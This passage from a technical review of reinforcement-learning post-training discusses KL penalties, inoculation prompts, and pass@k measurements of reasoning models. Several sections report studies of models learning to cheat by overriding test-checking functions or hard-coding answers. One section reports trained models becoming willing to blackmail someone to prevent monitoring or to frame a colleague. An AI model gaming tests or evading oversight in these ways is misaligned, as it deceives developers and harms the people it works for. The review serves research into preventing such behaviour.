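| Mild prohibition | below 20% | about 40% |
| Strict prohibition | below 20% | fell to zero |
| Penalty for detected cheating | below 20% | recovered and kept rising |
| Cheating examples removed | near zero | about 78% |

The prohibitions reduced cheating faster than the penalties did, but stricter wording made the model fail at least four puzzles in five. It solved none genuinely and cheated on less than 20%. This looks more like a breakdown of training than obedience, since the model would have earned more reward by either solving the puzzles or cheating. Such a collapse isn't expected from either the KL penalty or the sampling limit, and the study doesn't explain it.

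The published list of training settings contains no KL coefficient. If the run had no KL penalty, the prohibitions could have worked only through what the model sampled and how it responded to the prompt. If the run had a penalty, standard code would have put the same prohibitions in the reference policy's context. The results don't show which explanation is right, and they cover only one model.

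Another advantage of the reward penalties was that their effect carried over to other programming problems. As the penalty increased, cheating among solutions that passed the visible tests fell from 38% to 15% on one benchmark and from 14% to 3% on another. However, a penalty needs a cheating detector during training. Here, the detector only had to check whether the model had altered the files.

### Permitting cheating, then removing the permission

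Khalifa and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, an inoculation prompt. During training, they added a passage to the prompt telling the model that it could make the test always pass by overriding the checking function. With this passage, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B both cheated nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers removed it for evaluation, cheating almost disappeared.

As an earlier section explained, the objective doesn't determine how a policy behaves once a developer removes the guidance. In this case very little of the habit remained, even though the same kind of training without the passage taught both models to cheat on ordinary prompts. However, the prompt also reduced the share of puzzles genuinely solved, which fell early in training and recovered only partly.

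Both results may have occurred because the passage made cheating nearly universal very quickly. GRPO gets no training signal from reward once every response in a group earns the same amount, so reward would have changed the weights little after that point, and the model would have had little practice at solving puzzles. The study did not test this explanation.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* explains that the prompt leaves the update less to change. This assumes training towards a fixed set of preferred responses. Suppose the data would bring the probability of a bad behaviour to 90%. Training has to raise its log-probability by 4.5 if it starts at 1%, but by only 0.6 if the prompt has already raised it to 50%. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no fixed target. With a KL penalty, reward can multiply the behaviour's odds by the same factor whatever the prompt, so this argument applies less directly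 to Countdown-Code.

### Does permission prevent wider harm?

Some developers also use inoculation prompts to stop a model that learns to cheat from becoming harmful in unrelated ways. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so a correct program would fail. The prompt described ways to exploit the tests. In some runs it also called this acceptable, for example by describing reward hacking as "aligned behavior in this case".

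Models that learned to cheat without that permission also became more willing to do things like blackmail someone to prevent monitoring or frame a colleague for a violation. Their average misalignment scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 across runs. Models trained with the permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Each condition had five runs.

Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the permission before reinforcement learning instead of putting it in the prompt. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as helpful to developers. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged, but after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were higher, at 0.37 to 0.55. So a statement that works in the model's context may not work when it is trained into the weights. Adding an inoculation prompt still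 helped this model overall, although one of the prompts was unreliable.

Other evidence is mixed. Jose and Stastny report that MacDiarmid and colleagues found inoculation the most reliable of the remedies they tested against wider misalignment, while Golechha and colleagues, in an outside replication, found no measurable benefit on the models they used. The original result came from reinforcement learning at Anthropic and the replication used openly available environments, so differences in models or training could explain the disagreement.

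Inoculation can also make cheating appear sooner, because the prompt makes it more common in the rollouts. *Inoculation Prompting* suggests a version for reinforcement learning that would avoid this by sampling responses to the ordinary prompt and adding the permission only for the update. A related method, which *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* calls recontextualization, samples under a prompt that discourages the behaviour, then trains under one that permits it. Like some of the hint methods described earlier, both use one context for sampling and another for the update.

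### What remains after the prompt is gone

A model that rarely cheats on ordinary prompts may still cheat when asked to. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* tested this in supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to copy examples, with no reinforcement learning or KL penalty. In one task, the examples contained programs that hard-coded the expected answers. Without inoculation, the Qwen model hard-coded answers on 96% of new problems. When training included an English inoculation prompt and some clean examples, the rate fell to 5% on prompts that did not ask for hard-coding, but it was 76% when a user typed the training prompt or something close to it. Before fine-tuning, the model hard-coded answers on 32% of problems when asked, so the training had strengthened its tendency to do so on request.

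The paper's remedy is to use a new token that users can't type, train the model to associate it with the bad behaviour, and remove it before deployment. This reduced hard-coding on request to 30% for Qwen, about the level of the untrained model, and from 81% to 10% for OLMo, another open model. For Gemma it fell only from 80% to 74%. The method also did not reduce flattery of users or harassment. The paper concludes that it hides the behaviour instead of deleting it, and an attacker with access to the weights could recover part of it in two of the three models.

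### Where the penalty applies, and how strong it is

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applies a KL penalty only to the model's predictions of the prompt, not to its responses. On three tasks, this kept reward hacking below 3%, compared with up to 100% under ordinary training. Accuracy stayed the same or improved.

The theory of the exact optimum doesn't predict this. A sufficiently flexible policy could predict the prompt exactly as the reference does and still cheat in every response. The penalty must therefore work through the weights used to predict both the prompt and the response. This fits the earlier experiment by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, in which a penalty also changed predictions it did not cover. That penalty was applied under the model's default prompt and nearly prevented cheating under a different training prompt.

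The studies in this section also differ in what the reference had in context.

| Study | KL penalty | Reference's context |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and Sadigh, PPO version | β from 0.05 down to 0.01 | instruction and partner's last move |
| Yan and colleagues, PPO version | β of 0.01 or 0.1 | task, situation and permitted actions |
| Khalifa and colleagues | no coefficient listed | same training prompt, if there was a penalty |
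| Jose and Stastny | none in the main description of training | same training prompt, if there was a penalty |
| *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* | on prompt tokens only | the prompt |

None of them retrains a policy at several values of β with an instruction in the reference policy's context and then measures how often the trained policy follows it. The predicted trade-off between guidance and reward may therefore never have been tested directly.

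The closest experiment is by Yan and colleagues, who varied the KL weight in PPO. A large weight kept the agent close to the language model's proposals, while a small one encouraged exploration, and performance was fairly sensitive to the weight. However, their prompt described the task without forbidding or favouring any way of doing it, and they measured reward rather than whether the agent followed instructions.

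Hu and Sadigh also varied the weight of an instructed prior, but only after training, when they added it to the choices of a finished, uninstructed Hanabi agent. As the weight grew, the agent's score with copies of itself fell steadily. Its score with instructed partners rose at most from 21.13 to 21.30 for the rank instruction and from 21.86 to 22.04 for the colour instruction. Adding an instruction to a finished agent was a poor substitute for training with it, because the agent's learned values were still based on its old convention.

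Studies that vary β without guidance text show why the missing experiment matters. Zhang and colleagues, working on KL-regularised policy gradients for mathematical reasoning, got better results with a weight of 0.0001 than with 0.001. At weights this small, a slight advantage in reward can outweigh an instruction, as in the earlier examples. A developer who chose β for accuracy alone could therefore get a penalty far too weak to enforce the instruction.

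Countdown-Code would be a good place to test this, because it measures cheating exactly and already has a mild and a strict prohibition. An experimenter could measure how often the reference cheats under each prohibition, use the log-odds formula to predict the β at which cheating should return, and train with β above and below that value. Separate runs with the prohibition only in the reference's context would show how much of its effect comes from the penalty and how much from the trained model reading it.

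## Measurements of language models before and after reinforcement learning

After reinforcement learning, a language model usually solves more problems on its first attempt, but it may not solve any that its starting model couldn't solve with enough attempts. Researchers test this by giving both models hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem and comparing their pass@k. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier study in which training often improved pass@1 without expanding the set of problems that a model could solve in many attempts, and sometimes shrank that set. Other researchers dispute both the measurements and the conclusion.

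### Solutions kept, gained and lost

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) report detailed counts for several models, revised in February 2026. They treat a correct answer as within a model's effective support if its probability is above a small threshold. Many different responses lead to the same answer, so they can't measure this probability directly and estimate it by sampling. If k attempts all fail, the success rate is below about 3/k with 95% confidence, which is 0.037% for 8,192 attempts.

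They used 1,547 mathematics problems, with up to 8,192 attempts at each, and 1,857 problems in science, programming, logic and general knowledge, with up to 2,048 attempts at each. They also made up to 16,384 attempts at puzzles from a collection called Reasoning Gym, but the totals below exclude them. A problem counts as kept if both models solve it at least once, gained if only the trained model does, and lost if only the starting model does.

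| Trained model | β | Kept | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 0.0001 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | – | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 0 | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 0 | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 0 | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | – | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-1B, mathematics only | – | 761 | 83 | 104 |

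The values of β come from the developers' reports. A dash means that neither those reports nor Wu and colleagues give a value. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) is NVIDIA's recipe for very long training runs.

Every model in the table lost more problems than it gained. ProRL's second version gained 48 and lost 175. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the starting model solved 93.3% within 8,192 attempts and ProRL's first version solved 83.3%, a difference of three problems. But ProRL was much better with few attempts, averaging 65.4% accuracy per attempt on five sets of mathematics problems, compared with 54.5% for the starting model.

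Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. Two copies of the same model would also differ on a few problems that they rarely solve, but each copy would be equally likely to solve more of them. A split of 175 to 48 is far too uneven to be due to chance alone. The splits of 23 to 16 for Phi-4 and 104 to 83 for OLMo could be, so those two models may not have become worse overall.

Wu and colleagues also calculate gains as a share of the problems a trained model solves. They state that this share never exceeds 4% in their models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their table gives 10% for OLMo-2-1B, which is just below that range and had only 256 attempts per problem. A starting model with a 1% success rate on a problem fails all 256 attempts about 8% of the time, so some of OLMo's gains may be problems that its starting model could already solve.

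### Losses without a KL penalty

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) sets β to zero in every training stage of its released models, and *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) also removes the penalty. These models still lost two to three times as many problems as they gained, so the penalty can't have caused their losses.

A controlled comparison by Wu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset using either supervised training, which copies example solutions, or DAPO, a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty. With 256 attempts at each of the 1,547 mathematics problems, the supervised model solved 101 problems that the original model had not, and failed 50 that the original had solved. The DAPO model gained 48 and lost 112. The DAPO model did better on the first attempt, for example scoring 85.0% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems,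 compared with 78.2% for the supervised model.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning objective itself causes the shrinkage, but the comparison also changes where the training examples come from. Supervised training can show a model solutions that it would never have sampled.

ProRL used a penalty, and *Scaling Up RL* gives its coefficient β as 0.0001. With a reward range of 1, and before any rescaling of rewards, the log-odds bound is therefore 10,000, which excludes almost nothing.

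With a pass-or-fail reward, the exact optimum is a tilted distribution that raises the total probability of correct responses on every training problem that the reference sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Pass@k therefore can't fall on the training problems at any k. An appendix to *The Invisible Leash?* suggests that tilting could lower the total probability of correct responses, but the formula for the tilted distribution rules that out. The losses in pass@k must come from training that misses the optimum, or from side effects on problems outside the training set.

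The same appendix argues that training can't bring a response into effective support. Its proof covers updates that make wrong answers less likely, and shows that K such updates multiply the probability of a T-token response by at most e^(2ηKT), where η is the step size. This factor is finite, so a small enough starting probability stays negligible. But for 1,000 tokens, 1,000 updates and a step size of 0.00001, the factor could be e²⁰, or about 485 million. The proof also assumes that each token's score can be adjusted separately, whereas a real network uses the same weights for every token. The proof therefore doesn't rule out the gains that the study counted.

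### What small penalties and resets do in practice

A small β can matter more in a real run than at the exact optimum. Skywork's developers trained a model with β at 0.001, then continued from that checkpoint with and without the penalty. With the penalty, the KL divergence from the reference fell rapidly towards zero, so the policy was returning to its starting point. The log-odds bound at this β is about 1,000, which is far too loose to explain this. It possibly happened because the penalty acts on every token of every response, while the reward gives no signal when the responses in a group all succeed or all fail.

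Other runs suggest that a small penalty slows the narrowing of a policy. In an ablation in *Scaling Up RL*, the entropy of the model's outputs fell sharply with no penalty and fell less with a β of 0.0001. *ReToolSQL* (2026) compared no penalty with a schedule that set β to 0.005 for 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and zero after that. Entropy in a small Gemma 4 model fell from 0.40 to 0.20 with the schedule and to 0.10 with no penalty, and accuracy was 2.09% better with the schedule. Neither study counted how many problems its models could no longer solve.

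ProRL's developers trained in eight consecutive runs and also reset the reference when validation results fell or stopped improving. When they extended the first run, for instance, scores on programming contest problems dropped suddenly, and training recovered after a reset. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) shares their view that a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference eventually stalls training.

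The recovery is weak evidence for this view, because each reset also cleared the optimiser's state. Training can also stall without a penalty. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with β at zero for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy on new problems stopped improving after about five passes.

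### Lucky answers and discarded tokens

Pass@k counts an attempt as a success if the final answer is right, even if the reasoning is wrong. Wu and colleagues report that Wen and colleagues criticize this and propose counting an attempt only if the reasoning is also correct, which makes reinforcement learning look better.

Lucky guesses affect pass@k most when there are thousands of attempts and few possible answers. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A model that guesses at random in one response out of ten has a 56% chance of guessing the right answer at least once in 8,192 attempts. If training stopped the model from guessing, its pass@8,192 would fall even though it had lost no ability to solve problems.

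Luck is a less plausible explanation for the programming results, because the code has to pass tests. On the three programming benchmarks, ProRL's first version still lost 37 problems and gained 16.

The sampler may also exaggerate the losses. Wu and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens more likely, and with a top-p threshold of 95%. Suppose a correct solution begins with a token that has a probability of 20%, and the only alternative has 80%. At this temperature the correct token's probability falls to 9%, and the sampler can still draw it. If training lowers the original probability from 20% to 10%, the temperature lowers that further to 2.5%. The alternative then exceeds the 95% threshold by itself, so the sampler never draws the correct token.

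In this example, training halves the probability of a solution, and the measurement counts the solution as lost. A user with the same sampler settings would also lose it. But this loss doesn't show that the solution has become rare in the model's own distribution, and a less restrictive sampler would bring it back. Chen and colleagues used the same temperature and threshold, so their measurements have the same problem.

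### Training on problems the model already solves

Chen and colleagues think that falling pass@k hides real gains. Standard training draws eight responses per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the estimated success rate is 12.5%, and at that rate pass@256 is almost exactly 100%. Further training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it can still concentrate the policy on the solutions it already produces most often.

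The results fit this account. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A noticeable share of the problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable as training continued.

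They then trained only on problems where all eight responses had failed, and pass@256 rose above the starting model's on both hard benchmarks. This is a partial exception to the rule that training can reinforce only what it samples. Training had no correct responses to reinforce, but it made the sampled errors less likely, which left more probability for other responses, including correct solutions that had not yet been sampled.

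Their full method weights each problem by how much its pass@k could still rise with further training. It matched or beat the starting model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks they tested. On AIME 2025, its pass@256 was 63.3%, compared with 53.3% before training and 46.7% with GRPO, although ten percentage points is only three problems. Its first-attempt accuracy was lower than GRPO's on all four benchmarks, for example 37.1% compared with 39.6% on OlympiadBench.

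*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports a similar result for one model family on two mathematics benchmarks. Its method's advantage came mostly from preserving the ability to solve problems that the starting model could barely solve. Both results suggest that much of the shrinkage depends on which problems are used for updates, and that developers can avoid it without changing the reference policy.

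"Initially unsolvable" is too strong a description of the problems that Chen and colleagues tracked, because a model that fails a problem 256 times may still have a success rate of about 1% on it. Their experiments also cover a single training set and models of about 7 billion parameters.

### The case that long training adds ability

*ProRL* argues that shrinkage is typical of subjects the starting model had already trained on heavily, such as mathematics, and that long training can substantially expand ability in other subjects. *Scaling Up RL* trained a model on about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, programming, logic puzzles, science questions and instruction-following tasks. Average scores rose by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

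Those are scores for individual attempts, so they don't show that the model can solve anything new. Wu and colleagues' counts are more relevant, and they partly support the argument. Of the 48 problems that ProRL's second version gained, 39 were outside mathematics. It also gained ability on some Reasoning Gym puzzles, such as a hard form of graph colouring. But it lost 113 problems outside mathematics, so long training did not produce a net expansion there either. Four of the seven people who wrote *The Invisible Leash?* also contributed to *Scaling Up RL*, so the paper is not simply a rival group's critique.

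Wu and colleagues attribute many of the gains to new combinations of existing skills. On the puzzles where ProRL gained ability, the starting model rarely succeeded on the first attempt, but its pass@k rose steadily with more attempts. It could produce the parts of a solution but seldom put them together correctly.

A starting model's success rate on a complete puzzle can be a poor guide to what training can reach. Suppose a puzzle needs three steps and the starting model gets each one right 5% of the time. It solves the whole puzzle about once in 8,000 attempts, so a group of 16 rollouts would almost never contain a success. If other problems need only one of these steps, training on them could raise the success rate on each step to 80%, and the model would then solve the puzzle 51% of the time.

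Whether this is a new ability or an old one made reliable depends partly on the definition. Wu and colleagues write that gains never come from solutions "truly absent from the base distribution". No experiment of this kind could demonstrate such a gain, because a finite number of attempts can't establish that the base model had zero probability of producing a solution.

*Scaling Up RL* found that long training often produced no meaningful progress in the harder puzzle categories. The paper attributes this to missing skills or background knowledge and suggests further supervised training before reinforcement learning, which would make successful attempts common enough to reinforce.

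### Gains from output format

Some of the improvement had little to do with reasoning. ProRL's starting model did badly even on simple algebra and arithmetic puzzles because it put its answers in a mathematical box instead of between the special tags the instructions required. After training, it followed the instructions and scored well on these puzzles. *Scaling Up RL* concludes that formatting is relatively easy to learn.

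Wu and colleagues also found that, on a dice puzzle and a planning task called Boxnet, the starting model had some of the necessary ability but did not write its answers in the required form. To compare the models fairly, they changed the prompts and made the answer checker more lenient, so that it accepts, for example, fractions in a different notation and palindromes with spaces between the letters. Chen and colleagues similarly accepted a correct answer in any box in the response. This raised the starting model's score on every benchmark, and they interpret part of the gain from short training as better instruction following.

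The measured ability of a starting model therefore depends on its prompt. Suppose a model reasons correctly on 40% of attempts but uses the required format only once in a thousand. The checker then records a success rate of 0.04%, close to the lowest rate that 8,192 attempts can detect. A clearer prompt that leads the model to use the format half the time raises the rate to 20% without any training.

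The prompt also changes how far training has to move the policy. To reach a success rate of 40%, the log-odds of success must rise by 7.4 with the original prompt but only by 1.0 with the clearer one. If both the policy and the reference have the clearer prompt in context, reaching that rate incurs a much smaller KL penalty. These format results are indirect evidence that text in the reference's context can make behaviour easier to reach. They are weaker evidence about prohibitions, because the reward and the instruction favour the same responses in these experiments.

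### Task rewards and the model's own confidence

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning only makes a model more confident in what it already preferred. It used the same training method with two different rewards. One reward was 1 for a correct answer, and the other was the log-probability of the response under the starting model. If reinforcement learning only increased confidence, the second reward should work as well as the first.

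The confidence reward was unstable. With it, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 63.5% on MATH-500 at its best checkpoint but ended at 19.6%. With the task reward, the model ended at 66.9%. Short responses tend to have higher total probability, so the confidence reward pushed the model towards them. On harder competition problems with a 4-billion-parameter model, the task reward was consistently better, even with early stopping for the confidence runs.

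They also added a KL penalty to the task reward, using a reference whose probabilities they raised to a power, which makes its likely responses more likely. Smaller values of β gave better and more stable results. The experiments show that feedback about correctness adds something that the model's own confidence lacks. These are first-attempt scores, so they don't show whether the trained model solves problems that its starting model never would. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines the internals of models instead, and attributes the improvement to changes in the final output distribution, with no reshaping of the internal representations of arithmetic errors.

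### Changing what the model has in context

Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, attribute the ceiling to the form in which a model receives its task. In ordinary training, a model solving a puzzle chooses each move based on a transcript of all its previous moves. They replaced the transcript with a Markov state, in this case the puzzle's current position, which contains everything needed to choose the next move.

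With the same reinforcement learning algorithm, the change had a very large effect on Qwen3-4B.

| Puzzle | Trained on transcripts | Trained on positions |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 92.3% | 97.1% |
| Sokoban | 2.5% | 76.1% |
| Futoshiki | 0.2% | 75.0% |

In a simpler demonstration, a small neural network had to learn a sequence of ten correct actions, and any mistake sent it back to the start. It learned the sequence within 30,000 steps when its input was the current position, but had not reached the goal after 800,000 steps when its input was the list of previous actions.

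These results show that a low ceiling under one kind of context need not apply under another. They don't identify the reason, but including the position in the context may make good moves more common from the start, or make them easier to learn from the same number of successes. The method also needs a reliable way to update the position after each move. Yuan and Xie trained a separate model for this, which is easier for a board game than for most open-ended work.

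Yuan and Xie also cite a theorem by Foster and colleagues that connects the KL penalty with the sampling limit. In the worst case, the number of samples needed to find a nearly optimal policy is at least of the order of

min{C, exp(R/β)},

where R is the maximum reward and C is the largest factor by which the optimum raises any response's probability above the reference's. When rewards start at zero, C can never exceed exp(R/β), so C sets the limit. For a single response with a probability of one in a million that alone earns a reward of 1, C is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and nearly a million at β = 0.05. Lowering β puts the response within reach of the optimum but also makes the optimum harder to find. The theorem concerns the hardest cases, so training can be much faster when solutions share skills, as in the three-step puzzle.

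### Results on larger models

The counts of gained and lost problems only cover models up to 14 billion parameters. Within that range, larger models had smaller losses. The 7-billion-parameter AceReason-Nemotron lost 2.0% of the problems that its starting model could solve, and the 14-billion-parameter version lost 0.9%. The larger model was given half as many attempts and was tested on only one of the three programming benchmarks, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

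Wu and colleagues measured only 32 attempts per problem for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO. Average accuracy rose from 43.0% to 61.3%, and the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.61 to 0.61. Most of these problems have a single correct answer, so entropy would fall just because the model gave fewer different wrong answers. Wu and colleagues interpret the drop as a loss of diversity, but they acknowledge that this kind of convergence can be desirable.

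*ReToolSQL* also trained a 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. Its entropy was already low before training, at 0.17, and fell to between 0.02 and 0.08. The gains were smaller than for the small model, which *ReToolSQL* attributes partly to the low starting entropy. A model of any size that has already been trained extensively may therefore produce less varied outputs for reinforcement learning to use.

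### What the counts leave open about instructed references

None of these before-and-after measurements varies guidance text in the reference's context. Of these studies, *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to using an instructed reference. It prompts the starting model to correct each of the policy's responses with as few changes as possible. If the corrected version earns a higher reward, the policy trains on it.

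One study compared ordinary training of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on conversation and programming with training that used a prompted model's corrections. The reward levelled off under a KL penalty towards a fixed reference, and rose and then collapsed without any constraint. With the corrections, it kept rising while the policy moved steadily further from its starting point. On four programming benchmarks, a smaller model trained with the corrections scored 30.8% higher, in relative terms, than one trained with DAPO.

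The prompted model helps here because it has the policy's latest response in context, so its corrections change as the policy does. A reference with a fixed instruction can't do this. Ma and colleagues also train directly on the corrected text rather than penalising divergence from the prompted model, so their results don't test the tilted distribution with guidance text.

The other studies count correct answers, which the reward favours. A developer who forbids a shortcut is concerned with behaviour that the reward may favour but the instruction discourages. Counting rare successes is a poor way to establish that such a shortcut is out of reach. In the coding example, the instructed reference special-cases the tests on 0.001% of attempts, so a sample of 8,192 attempts would include at least one instance only about 8% of the time. This method would therefore usually class special-casing as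 outside the reference's effective support. Yet when special-casing earned 1.0 and everything else earned 0.5, the exact optimum at β = 0.02 special-cased on nearly every attempt.
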